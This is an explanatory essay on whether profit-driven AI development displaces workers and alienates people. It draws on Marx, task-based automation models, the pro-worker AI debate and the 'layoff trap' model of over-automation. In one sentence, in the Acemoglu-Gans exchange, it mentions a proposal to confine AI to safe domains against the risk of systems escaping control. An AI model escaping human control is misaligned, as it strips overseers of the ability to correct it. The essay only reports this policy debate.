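# Does Profit-Driven AI Development Make People Obsolete and Alienated? The Arguments, the Evidence and the Alternative Incentives

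## What the argument claims, step by step

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human judgement, such as drafting a letter, writing a program or answering a customer's complaint. Private companies build most of the leading systems and expect to profit from them. Some economists, philosophers and political writers argue that the pursuit of profit will lead these companies to favour AI that replaces people over AI that helps them. They argue that ordinary people will lose their livelihoods, then their political influence, and with these much of what gives their lives purpose.

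Karl Marx raised this worry in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*. He complained that production under private ownership replaces labour with machines, throws some workers back into "barbarous types of labor" and turns the others into machines. AI extends the complaint to office and creative work, which earlier machines mostly did not affect.

### The five steps

The argument is easier to test in pieces. It runs as follows.

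1. Developers and adopters follow profit. The companies that build AI and the employers who buy it choose whatever pays best. This could be wrong of some of them, for instance where a founder holds to a mission or the law ties directors to one.
2. Profit favours replacing people over helping them. A product that removes a salary from the books, the critics think, sells for more than one that makes the salaried person better at the job. The claim concerns the direction of technology, meaning which kinds of invention people develop, as distinct from how fast invention proceeds. If customers would pay as much for tools that make human skill more valuable (the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson call these pro-worker AI), then the pursuit of profit is harmless on this point.
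3. Replacement outruns the creation of new work. Machines have taken over tasks for more than two centuries, and employers have kept finding other things for people to do. The critics expect the finding to fall behind the taking over.
4. People whose labour nobody needs lose bargaining power and political weight. Employers need not raise their pay, and governments have less reason to listen to them. Votes, courts and unions might protect them all the same.
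5. The same people lose meaningful activity and ties to others. Here the critics assume that work supplied these things, and that people will not find them elsewhere.

Any of the five steps can fail while the others hold. Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely, given the steps before it, should think the whole argument is about 33% likely (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some of the outcomes could happen even if the full argument fails. For example, chatbots could come between people even in an economy with jobs for everyone.

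### An office with ten tasks

Economists who study automation often use the task model, which treats production as a set of tasks, each done by either a person or a machine. For example, an insurance claims office might have ten tasks, from opening the post to negotiating with claimants, each of which keeps one person busy. If the office buys software that takes over three of these tasks, it has automated them, and it now needs seven people to handle the same volume of claims. Somebody then has to hear appeals against the software's decisions. This is a new task, meaning work that did not exist before and that needs a person, and it brings the staff up to eight.

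Suppose the office also gives its negotiator a program that summarises each file, so that she settles twice as many cases in a day. She still does the negotiating, so this is augmentation, which means technology that makes a person more productive at a task they still do. Augmentation can still reduce her hours, because if the number of claims stays the same, she has only half a day's negotiating to do each day. The label also depends on how finely an economist divides the work. An economist who listed "reading the file" as a separate task would record the same program as automation.

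The office can regain its lost jobs without restoring the workers' share of its income. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, and it can also be calculated for a single firm. If each task brings in the same income, and the owner keeps the income from the automated tasks, the workers' share starts at 100%, falls to 70% after the automation, and rises to 8/11, or about 73%, with the new task. Lower prices might then attract more clients. If the volume of claims rose by a quarter, the staff would return to ten, since 8 × 1.25 = 10, but the workers' share would stay at about 73% because people would still be doing eight of the eleven tasks.

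Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect and the arrival of new tasks for people the reinstatement effect. In their model, new tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour. Applying the model to industry-level data, they attributed slower employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In their interpretation, the balance between the two effects had already begun to shift against workers. Their data predate today's AI systems, though, and slower employment growth is far less severe than people having no work.

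The office example also involves externalities, which are costs or benefits of a decision that fall on someone other than the person who makes it. The manager weighed the price of the software against three salaries, but not the trade the sandwich shop downstairs would lose or the unemployment benefit taxpayers would have to fund. If a rival office copies the idea of an appeals clerk, it gains from an invention it didn't pay for, and the first office has less reason to look for new tasks. Much of the case against profit-driven AI rests on effects like these, because a manager who bore all the costs of automating and received all the benefits of inventing new work would have far less reason to automate too much.

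Marxist writers add a reason why an employer might prefer the software even where it costs as much as the clerk. An employer who hires someone buys only a capacity to work for an agreed time, and has to supervise the worker to turn that capacity into effort. Machines hardly pose this problem. Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, trace the idea from Marx's *Capital* to Harry Braverman, who revived it in the 1970s. Braverman thought that managers deal with the problem by keeping the planning to themselves and leaving workers narrow, repetitive steps, which need little training and so cost less. Later writers in the same tradition found him too sweeping. Andrew Friedman observed that managers who meet resistance often give workers leeway, to make use of their adaptability. If he is right, a profit-seeking employer will sometimes prefer a skilled worker with some discretion,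 though we cannot tell from theory alone how often.

### Two senses of "obsolete"

Economic obsolescence means that human labour is no longer worth what it costs to employ, so people cannot earn a living from it. This has not happened in the claims office, where eight people still draw salaries. It would happen across an economy only if machines did nearly every task, including new ones, for less than a person needs to live on.

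Political obsolescence is the state in which governments and firms no longer depend on ordinary people and so have less reason to serve them. It can occur without economic obsolescence, and vice versa. Pensioners live without selling their labour, but governments court them because they vote. A state that lives on oil revenue may largely ignore its citizens even if they all have jobs. Writers who warn of an "intelligence curse" expect income from AI to have the same effect.

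Workers can lose bargaining power well before either state arrives. Marx called the unemployed and underemployed the industrial reserve army, and, as Qin and Cheon explain, he held that their competition for scarce jobs lowers the wages and bargaining power of everyone still at work. The three clerks who left the claims office would gladly take any of the eight remaining jobs, and the eight people who hold those jobs know it. This mechanism weakens workers against employers, but the critics need a separate argument to show that voters lose power over governments.

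### Alienation

The argument's other claim is that people become alienated, meaning estranged from their work, its product, their own abilities or other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation* entry describes the general idea behind all uses of the word as a problematic separation between a self and something that properly belongs with it.

Marx found four such separations in wage labour. The first is from the product, which belongs to someone else, and the more the worker makes, the more he adds to the wealth that has power over him. The second is from the work itself. He works because he must, feels at home only when he is not working, and would shun the work "like the plague" if nothing compelled him. The third is from his own human capacities. Animals produce what they or their young immediately need, whereas people can produce freely and consciously, even according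 to "the laws of beauty". For Marx this capacity makes them human, and wage labour reduces it to a way of staying alive. The fourth, separation from other people, follows from the others. Someone else owns the product and commands the work, and each person comes to see others from his position as a worker.

Marx's account does not fit AI neatly, because his worker suffers from having a job, while the critics of AI fear mostly for people who will lose theirs. If wage labour is as bad as he describes, a machine that ends it takes away an activity that was already foreign to the worker. The critics therefore need a further premise, either that paid work today gives people some of the free activity Marx thought it denied them, or that people will find none after the work has gone. Marx also did not blame the machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a passage in *Capital* where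 he approves of workers who had learnt to attack the way capital used machinery rather than the machinery itself. He expected the same technology to free people from uncreative tasks under communism, but never explained in detail how.

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, sees the same ambiguity in systems that produce text, images and code. People who write or draw for a living may lose both an income and a way to express who they are. But the systems may also relieve people of tedious tasks, and he thinks the outcome may depend on the institutions in which people use them. Klenk also describes how people could become estranged from one another for reasons unrelated to work. Users may grow attached to a chatbot because its replies resemble a person's, and its constant attention may teach them to expect more than any human partner can give. Some users have grieved after a company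 changed the software, so the attachment is real even though the chatbot offers no mutual understanding.

None of this is easy to measure, and sociologists wanted something they could put in a questionnaire. Melvin Seeman (1959), in *On The Meaning of Alienation*, divided the idea into five parts:

- powerlessness, the expectation that one's own actions will not bring about what one wants;
- meaninglessness, the sense that one does not understand the events one is caught up in and cannot predict how they will turn out;
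- normlessness, the expectation that only socially disapproved means will lead to one's goals;
- isolation, which later researchers have taken as the feeling of separation from one's community;
- self-estrangement, which in work means doing a job that brings no reward in itself.

The division is useful because a person can have one of these problems without the others. In *On the Personal Consequences of Alienation in Work*, Seeman (1967) used a random sample of the male work force in a Swedish community to study men whose work was not rewarding in itself. Critics of industrial society had predicted that such men would feel powerless, turn against other groups and withdraw from politics. Seeman found little support for this prediction. His result counts against assuming that dull work leads to political apathy, but he studied the effects of bad jobs, not job loss, and one Swedish community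 in the 1960s is a narrow basis for generalizing.

Questionnaires also cannot settle whether someone is alienated, however well they are worded. Philosophers distinguish subjective alienation, which a person feels, from objective alienation, which is a failure to develop one's capacities, whether or not one minds. A clerk who contentedly approves the software's decisions all day will report high job satisfaction, but Marx would still call him alienated. Whether Marx would be right depends on what human beings need in order to flourish, and two researchers with the same survey results can disagree about that.

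### Which evidence bears on which step

| Step | Main evidence | What researchers can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and adopters follow profit | Company documents, surveys of workers | What firms tell investors they intend, and what workers want from AI | Whether firms carry out their plans |
| Profit favours replacement | Economic models | Under which assumptions profit-seeking firms automate too much, and for whom it is too much | Whether the assumptions hold |
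| Replacement outruns new tasks | Records of jobs, pay and AI use | What has happened so far, and to which workers | How far AI caused it, and what stronger systems will do |
| Unneeded people lose power | Political reasoning, historical comparison | Whether a mechanism is plausible and has worked in similar cases | Whether AI resembles those cases |
| People lose meaning and ties | Experiments, surveys, records of chatbot use | Whether using AI changed participants' skill, motivation or loneliness | Effects over many years, and objective alienation |

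In labour-market research, an occupation's exposure is an estimate of the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. It can easily be misread as a count of lost jobs. In the claims office, AI does three of the original ten tasks and speeds up a fourth, so exposure is 40%, but headcount fell by 20%, from ten to eight. If there had been a quarter more claims, headcount would not have fallen.

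### The case against the argument

An economist who rejects the argument would begin with competition. Rival offices can buy the same software, so none of them keeps the saving for long, and policyholders end up with cheaper insurance. They spend the difference on other things, which somebody has to produce, and the lower price brings the offices more business. New tasks also add to the demand for labour. On meaning, the economist would reply that much of the work machines take over was already alienating, and that there was plenty of drudgery before capitalism. *Measuring Detachment and Discontent*, a history of postwar research on alienation, recounts that the American sociologist Robert Blauner blamed the splitting-up of industrial work for workers' powerlessness, meaninglessness and isolation, and argued that full automation could give them back control, purpose and belonging.

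The economic half of this reply is strong as long as people remain better or cheaper than machines at something the policyholders want to buy. If machines can do the additional work too, the extra spending goes to machines instead of workers. Blauner's hope has a similar condition, since control over an automated plant is valuable only to the people who still work there.

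## Economic theory: do developers build the wrong kind of AI?

Profit does not obviously favour replacing people. An employer can gain from a tool that makes its staff more productive or from one that replaces them, and should pay for whichever adds more to its profit. Developers should therefore build what employers will pay for. Anyone who thinks developers are building the wrong kind of AI has to explain where this reasoning fails.

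Economists' usual case for markets rests on the invisible-hand theorem, which holds that, under idealised conditions, markets make efficient use of the resources an economy already has. Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the theorem does not apply to technological progress, so theory gives no reason to expect the free market to favour the most desirable inventions. He also lists losses to workers that employers leave out when they compare a salary with the price of a machine. Workers cannot fully insure themselves against losing a job, and a job brings company, structure and status that they cannot buy separately.

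Still, markets could produce too little automation as well as too much, so critics need to explain why too much is more likely. They also need to say what they mean by "wrong". AI development can go wrong by leaving the whole economy poorer than it could be, or by leaving workers poorer even though owners and customers gain more than the workers lose. Economists make both complaints, often in the same paper, but each needs different evidence.

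### Where a bias might come from

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019) argues that research can favor automation over the creation of new tasks because inventors build on earlier inventions. If automation is further along, it gives the next researcher more to build on, and it can keep its lead even when creating new tasks would have been better for society in the end. Acemoglu and Restrepo also worried about automation that is only just good enough to replace workers. If a machine does a clerk's work for 2% less than her salary, she loses her whole salary but prices barely fall, so customers have little extra to spend on anything that might employ her.

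The economist Erik Brynjolfsson was more concerned with bargaining power. In *The Turing Trap* (2022) he argued that AI researchers had put too much effort into matching human abilities, an aim that goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a person. A machine that matches a worker can replace her, and then she cannot demand a share of what it produces. If the machine instead lets her do something that neither could do alone, she remains indispensable. Brynjolfsson called replacement a trap because people who lose economic power also lose political power, and then cannot change the arrangement. He argued that managers add to the problem because it is easier to put a machine into an existing process than to invent a new process.

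In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz asked when a government should try to influence which technologies are developed. If it could tax the winners and compensate the losers at no cost, it could let inventors pursue whatever produces the most and then share out the proceeds. But real taxes and transfers are costly and incomplete, and inventors have no reason to consider how their inventions affect other people's wages. In their model, it can therefore be worth giving up some output for technologies that raise poorer workers' pay, especially where the safety net is worse. They also found that as machines push down the value of labour, steering at first becomes more useful, but past some point redistribution does more good.

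### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make the most detailed case in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. By expertise they mean the know-how a particular task requires, and it is well paid only if it is both needed and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in the United States the guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Guards earn less mainly because almost any able-bodied adult can learn their job in one to three days.

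Their main illustration compares three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who need special training and had a median US salary of $79,000 in 2024. The first, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, uses cameras on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through the work. Mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them, because airlines would no longer need to pay extra for trained workers. The second, the AMT Assistant, helps a trained mechanic diagnose faults, recommends tests and fills in the paperwork. It could help mechanics take on rare and difficult problems, but it could also let beginners do work that airlines used to reserve for veterans, which might leave the veterans worse off. The third, AMT Liftoff, trains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that work yet, so the newcomers would not compete with existing workers.

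Acemoglu and colleagues generalise from such cases to five categories. All five raise output per hour of work, but they affect the value of expertise and the labour share differently.

| Category | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
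| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Automation | A robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A device that lets a medical technician read blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| New-task-creating | Fibre-optic cabling and occupancy sensors in buildings | Rises | Rises | Yes |

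A better hand tool does not count as pro-worker, because it can lower workers' earnings. An electrician with an electric cable stripper finishes sooner, but once every electrician has one, the price of wiring falls. If customers do not want much more wiring, electricians can end up earning less. New tasks avoid this problem because they create demand for know-how that few people have yet. Electricians who learn to plan, install and maintain the fibre-optic system, for example, are not competing with people who already knew how. Of the aircraft tools, the Automator is pure automation and Liftoff is unequivocally pro-worker. The Assistant falls into two categories because it creates some new tasks and levels some expertise.

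Historical evidence gives the theory some support. The labour share in the United States rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, whereas it should have been falling since the Industrial Revolution if automation were the only influence on it. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to new work, and cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. They also note that the labour share in 2020 was higher in North America, at 60.5% of national output, than in sub-Saharan Africa, at 51.8%, although North America is far more automated. That comparison is weak evidence because the two regions differ in many other ways.

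People who lose their jobs to automation do not always get the new jobs. After 1980, automation in the United States disproportionately affected production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and required more education. Other new jobs need little expertise. Amazon, for example, created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and the pay was low because many people could do them.

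Existing AI tools are harder to classify than hypothetical ones. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, built a tool that drafts maintenance reports, and its engineers reportedly finish them in half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the tool to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no data on wages. They also regard Empowerment Companion, an assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results with computer vision, as potentially pro-worker. They do not describe Amazon's app for hiring, monitoring and dismissing some of its delivery drivers that way, although they guess that it uses much the same technology. They attribute the difference to the designers' intentions, and admit that employers might find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses its app.

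Their clearest success, though modest, is a chatbot that developers at one delivery platform in China added for couriers with impaired hearing. Couriers there often have to phone customers to get into a building, which put these couriers at a disadvantage. The chatbot turns text into speech and speech into text, and once they had it, the gap between their customer reviews and those of other couriers closed.

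### Which failures come from profit?

Acemoglu and colleagues think that companies neglect tools of this kind. They call this an informal assessment, since nobody has an authoritative estimate of how much investment goes to such tools and how much to automation. They doubt that automation is simply more profitable, mainly because software that acts alone has to be nearly flawless, whereas a tool that supports an expert can be useful even if it makes mistakes, since the expert is there to catch them. This is a good argument while AI makes frequent mistakes, but it gets weaker as the systems improve.

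They then turn to market failures, by which they mean incentives that lead companies away from the technology that would be best overall. The failure most directly due to profit involves rents, meaning pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose the insurance claims office pays an experienced clerk $60,000. In her next-best job, she would earn $40,000 and produce work worth the same amount. Software that does her current work costs $50,000, so the owner saves $10,000 by buying it. But the economy spends $50,000 on software to free labour worth $40,000, and is $10,000 worse off. The clerk loses $20,000, of which half goes to the owner and half is wasted.

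So an employer can profit from automation that makes the economy less productive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo suggesting that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn such rents. Employers in conflict with a union have a similar motive, since a pro-worker tool would make their staff harder to replace.

If buyers want automation for these reasons, developers who seek profit will supply it. They may keep supplying it because of path dependence, meaning that earlier choices limit later ones. The leading AI companies have learned to build and sell automation software, and a pro-worker product might compete with what they already sell. Start-ups often build on these companies' platforms and hope to sell to them. The incumbents therefore have a profit motive to keep automating, but if pro-worker tools are really worth more, an outsider should have a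 profit motive to build them. The failure thus depends on market power as well as on profit.

Other causes have little to do with profit. ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026) describes a later paper in which Acemoglu argues that businesses expect technology companies to offer them only automation tools and plan accordingly, while technology companies assume that businesses want little else. Both could be losing money as a result. Workers can contribute to the problem if they are reluctant to learn the skills that pro-worker tools require.

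The last cause on the list is ideology. Acemoglu and colleagues believe that the AI field's highest goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities, and that this draws effort away from tools for workers. Researchers at a university or government laboratory could share that goal. If ideology is the main cause, workers would be better off with developers who cared more about profit, because those developers would notice the market they were missing for such tools. Profit-seeking is harmful by itself only in the argument about rents, which covers only workers who earn more than they could elsewhere.

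### Is "pro-worker" a property of the tool?

The economist Joshua Gans objects that the definition contains a paradox. A technology that expands what workers can do makes their skills more common, but skills are valuable partly because they are rare. He compares this with education, which also narrows gaps in expertise. People who could read did well when few others could, and lost that advantage once schools taught everyone, yet nobody says universal schooling was bad for workers. Gans would begin instead by asking what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution. He grants that Acemoglu and colleagues spend some time on this, but sees no clear connection between their answer and the policies they recommend.

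They could reply that they call levelling technologies ambiguous rather than harmful, and explicitly allow that a technology can be good for society without being pro-worker. The argument about rents also meets Gans's demand by identifying a gap between what the employer saves and what the economy gains. But he is right that the category is hard to apply, and their own example of taxis shows why.

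Ride-hailing apps removed drivers' need to know a city's streets. Between 2000 and 2018, US taxi drivers' average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average. The number of drivers grew by around 60% according to the paper's main text, though the counts in its endnotes imply 170%. Even with the lower figure, drivers' total earnings rose by about 31% relative to the economy-wide average (1.6 × 55/67 ≈ 1.31). Acemoglu and colleagues do not count ride-hailing as pro-worker because it devalued what existing drivers knew, though drivers who had left worse jobs might disagree.

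Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that a technology's effect on labour depends on the economy rather than on the technology itself. His first example is fertiliser, which raises harvests without taking over anyone's task. The same fertiliser can reduce or increase farm employment, depending on how much more food people buy when it gets cheaper. The number of workers farms need is the amount of food they sell divided by the amount each worker produces. If fertiliser doubles what each worker produces and people buy 10% more food, farms need only 55% as many workers (1.1/2 = 0.55). If people instead buy three times as much food, farms need 50% more workers.

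Cash machines had the opposite result. They automated a task that bank tellers used to do, but Tadepalli, drawing on an essay by David Oks, says that they increased demand for bank branches and so helped teller employment. Teller jobs declined later, when the iPhone made mobile banking possible and customers needed branches less, although nobody designed the phone to imitate a teller.

Mobile banking is a weaker example than the other two. A phone does not resemble a teller, but a banking app makes transfers and shows balances, which tellers used to do, so an economist using the task model could reasonably classify it as automation. Tadepalli also counts jobs, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues classify technologies mainly by their effect on the value of expertise and the labour share. They accept that automation may increase employment and that tools which help workers may reduce their earnings,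 so fertiliser and cash machines both fit their table. Tadepalli acknowledges that their framework allows for such effects but complains that their rhetoric does not match it.

He does have a good case against the word "unambiguously". New tasks in one trade can remove work in another. For example, fibre-optic cable brought new work to electricians, but fibre-optic networks carry much of the traffic that mobile banking depends on.

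This matters for policy because somebody would have to decide which tools to support. The US Patent and Trademark Office has a search tool that finds documents similar to those an examiner has marked as relevant. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call it pro-worker, assuming that examiners will use the saved time for deeper comparisons. If examiners finish sooner instead, the tool may only save labour. Tadepalli concludes that a government awarding research grants could not certify such a tool as pro-worker. He has more sympathy for measures that change employers' incentives, such as taxing labour and software alike, but he would call them redistribution.

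The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, thinks that steering is basically impossible because inventors do not know whether their inventions will complement human labour or replace it. That seems too strong, because a funder who supported many projects would only need to predict this more often than chance. Tools that require a trained user, for example, plausibly help trained users more often than tools that do not. However, neither Tadepalli nor Acemoglu and colleagues offer evidence on how well a funder could predict an invention's effect on labour.

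### Can anyone choose the direction?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) deny in *The future of AI is already written* that there is a choice to make. They were writing for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They agree with the critics that economic incentives favour replacing people, but think this is inevitable and good.

Their historical evidence is that people tend to invent things soon after they become possible. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, and they too had irrigation, street grids and tax collectors.

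Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can restrict a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power. They think governments fail to restrict technologies that offer a large advantage nothing else provides, and they count both nuclear weapons and AI among these. They illustrate AI's advantage with the example of cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

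Simultaneous inventions show that a discovery rarely depends on one person. They are much weaker evidence about how much money goes into each line of research or how employers use the results, which are the choices Acemoglu and colleagues want to influence. They describe pro-worker AI as a different way of using existing and emerging technologies, not as a separate technology that someone has to discover first. Barnett and colleagues also concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and a twenty-year delay would cover much of a mechanic's career.

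The cleaning example is more persuasive, but it assumes a robot that cleans as well as a person and costs less. If such machines existed for every task, old or new, Korinek and Stiglitz's case for turning to redistribution would apply. Acemoglu and colleagues believe AGI is distant but say they cannot rule it out, and they think it foolish to plan as if it were certain.

Other critics dispute the determinism itself. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. Jan Kulveit grants that humanity is not very coordinated now, but objects that Mechanize's argument leaves out the possibility that coordination could improve.

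Acemoglu and Gans both believe that people choose the direction of AI, but they disagree about how to choose it. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects a series of questions about AI that Acemoglu posted on Twitter in October 2026, with Gans's replies. Acemoglu argued that if AI is going to transform jobs, politics and daily life, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He was largely unconvinced that competition between laboratories, together with their leaders' ethics, would lead AI in a good direction.

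Gans agreed that somebody always chooses the objective an AI system learns to pursue, and that people in the laboratories are now imposing their choices on everyone else. But he opposed Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe domains, which addressed the risk of systems escaping control rather than job losses. Gans thought this limit would discourage experiments and leave them to a few organisations, and he preferred to deal with harms as they appear.

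Whether the same approach would work for jobs depends on how strong path dependence is. If developers can easily switch from automation to tools for workers, society loses little by waiting. If each year of automation research makes such research more attractive the next year, as Acemoglu and Restrepo argued, changing direction later will be harder.

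## Economic theory: do competing employers automate too much?

Employers might automate too much even if developers offered them every kind of tool at a fair price. The three clerks who left the insurance claims office used to spend their salaries, and the firms that sold to them now sell less. If many employers replace people at the same time, each loses customers because of the others' layoffs.

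*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this worry mathematically. It argues that competing firms automate more than is best for their own owners, and that they would do so even if every manager foresaw the result.

### The layoff trap

The model has one sector with N identical firms. Each firm starts with one worker per task and chooses what share of its tasks to hand over to AI. Each automated task costs one worker her job. Three quantities determine the firm's choice:

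- s is the saving on each automated task, which is the wage w minus the cost of the AI.
- ℓ is the spending that the sector loses when one worker loses her job. It equals λ(1 − η)w, where λ is the share of wages that workers spend on the sector's products, and η is the share of lost income that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits.
- k sets the cost of fitting AI into the firm's work. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and once a firm has automated a share a of its tasks, the next one costs k × a to integrate.

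The firms split the sector's sales equally. When one firm automates a task, the sector loses ℓ in sales, but that firm bears only ℓ/N of the loss and its rivals bear the rest. The firm's gain from automating one more task is s − ℓ/N − ka, so it stops when

a = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms chose a common rate to maximise their joint profit, they would count all the lost sales and stop at

a = (s − ℓ)/k.

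The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, as long as both shares lie between 0 and 100%.

Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and AI can do her task for $30, so s is $70. Suppose also that k is $100, there are ten firms, workers spend half their wages in the sector, and a displaced worker recovers 30% of her lost income. She then has $70 a day less and spends $35 less in the sector, so ℓ is $35. Each firm bears only $3.50 of that loss, so it automates until the next task costs $66.50 to integrate, which happens at 66.5% of its tasks. If the firms acted together, they would stop at 35%.

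By automating too much, the firms' owners miss out on most of the profit they could have gained. The table shows how much each firm's daily profit rises per initial task, compared with no automation.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Rise in profit per original task, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.59 |
| 10 | 66.5% | $1.16 |
| Very many | 70% | Close to $0 |

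A monopolist does not overshoot, because it bears all the lost sales itself. With two firms, the overshoot is already half of its largest possible size. Competition weakens each firm's reason to hold back, because each bears a smaller share of the damage, whereas economists usually expect competition to discipline firms.

Foresight doesn't help because a firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. If one of the ten firms limited its automation to 35% while the others went to 66.5%, it would give up $4.96 a day per original task, and its nine rivals would gain $9.92 between them. If the others all held back, it would still earn more by going to 66.5%. A voluntary agreement would therefore collapse, since every firm that signed it would profit from breaking it. Of the six remedies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested, only a tax on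 each automated task closed the gap completely.

Better AI could mean cheaper AI or AI that produces more. A lower price raises s, which raises both rates by the same amount, so the gap doesn't change. Higher output per task widens the gap. If AI does twice the work a clerk did, a firm that automates before its rivals has more to sell and takes a larger share of customers' spending. Its rivals have the same incentive, and once they have all automated, each is back to its original share. The joint optimum doesn't change, because total sales depend on what workers earn, not on how much the firms produce. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place.

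Easier integration, by contrast, can eventually close the gap between how much the firms automate and how much would maximise their joint profit. If k fell from $100 to $66.50, the ten firms would automate everything, while their joint optimum would be about 53%. But if k fell below $35, replacing every worker would also maximise joint profit. In the most extreme version of the trap, integration is free and every firm ends up poorer than if none had automated. This happens only if the saving is smaller than the lost sales, which in the example means AI would have to cost more than $65 a day. So the trap is worst for owners when AI is only somewhat cheaper than people. If AI is very cheap and easy to install, the owners do well and only the workers lose.

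### Does the lost spending disappear?

In the basic model, a task yields the same output whether a person or a machine does it, and the price falls until customers have bought everything. So when the sector loses $35 in sales, buyers get the same quantity of goods for $35 less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up profits and wages in money and leave out this gain to buyers. They acknowledge a version of this problem, saying that their measure understates what people can consume when AI raises output.

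The automation still does harm when buyers are counted. The lost demand cancels out, but the worker loses $70 a day, as much as the firm saves before integration costs. If her lower earnings reflect what she now produces, the automation is wasteful for the same reason as in Acemoglu and colleagues' argument about rents, whether or not the trap exists.

How far firms over-automate also depends on what counts as a sector. Few people spend half their wages in one industry. If workers spent 5% of their wages on the sector's products, the ten firms would automate 69.65% of their tasks, about three percentage points more than the joint optimum of 66.5%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at a single sector understates the problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. That is a fair point, but it makes the relevant "sector" most of the economy, and the model's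 other simplifications then matter more.

One of these assumptions is that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Relaxing it has a surprisingly small effect. If owners spent half their profits there, the ten firms would automate 63.6% of their tasks instead of 66.5%, and the joint optimum would stay at 35%. The owners' spending returns some money to the sector, but each firm still shares it with nine others.

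The model also assumes that wages are fixed. If displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and pay falls to $80, AI saves firms less money, so they automate less. They automate about 47% of tasks, while the joint optimum at that wage is 22%, so the gap narrows from 31.5 to about 25 percentage points. It would disappear if wages fell far enough towards the $30 cost of the AI, though workers would be unlikely to welcome that. Letting firms enter and leave the market does not remove the problem, because each remaining firm still bears only a fraction of the lost sales it causes.

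### Could a central bank replace it?

Governments and central banks can add to spending when it falls short. The layoff-trap model has no central bank, but *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) includes one. In this model, workers spend everything they earn, while owners of capital save much of their income. AI lets firms automate more tasks, which raises what the economy could produce but shifts income from workers to owners, who spend less of it.

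If the central bank leaves interest rates (after inflation) unchanged, the economy slumps. In Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example, AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and potential output by 10%, but actual output falls by about 7% because customers do not buy all that the economy could now make. If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom, led at first by investment. Workers' consumption drops in the early years and later rises above its starting level. They call their numbers highly speculative and do not predict a slump.

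If the central bank kept total spending constant however much firms automated, no firm's layoffs would reduce another's sales, and ℓ in the layoff trap model would effectively be zero. The ten firms in the example would automate 70% of their tasks, slightly more than before, but this would no longer be excessive because 70% would also be their joint optimum.

It is less clear whether a central bank could do this. Fornaro and Wolf identify two obstacles. First, when machines take over tasks, firms want fewer workers at the going wage, so full employment requires lower real wages (what pay can buy). Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so the central bank has to accept some inflation to bring real wages down. Second, weak spending by workers may later require interest rates below zero, which central banks can hardly deliver. Employment subsidies would ease both problems by making workers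 cheaper to hire and giving them more to spend.

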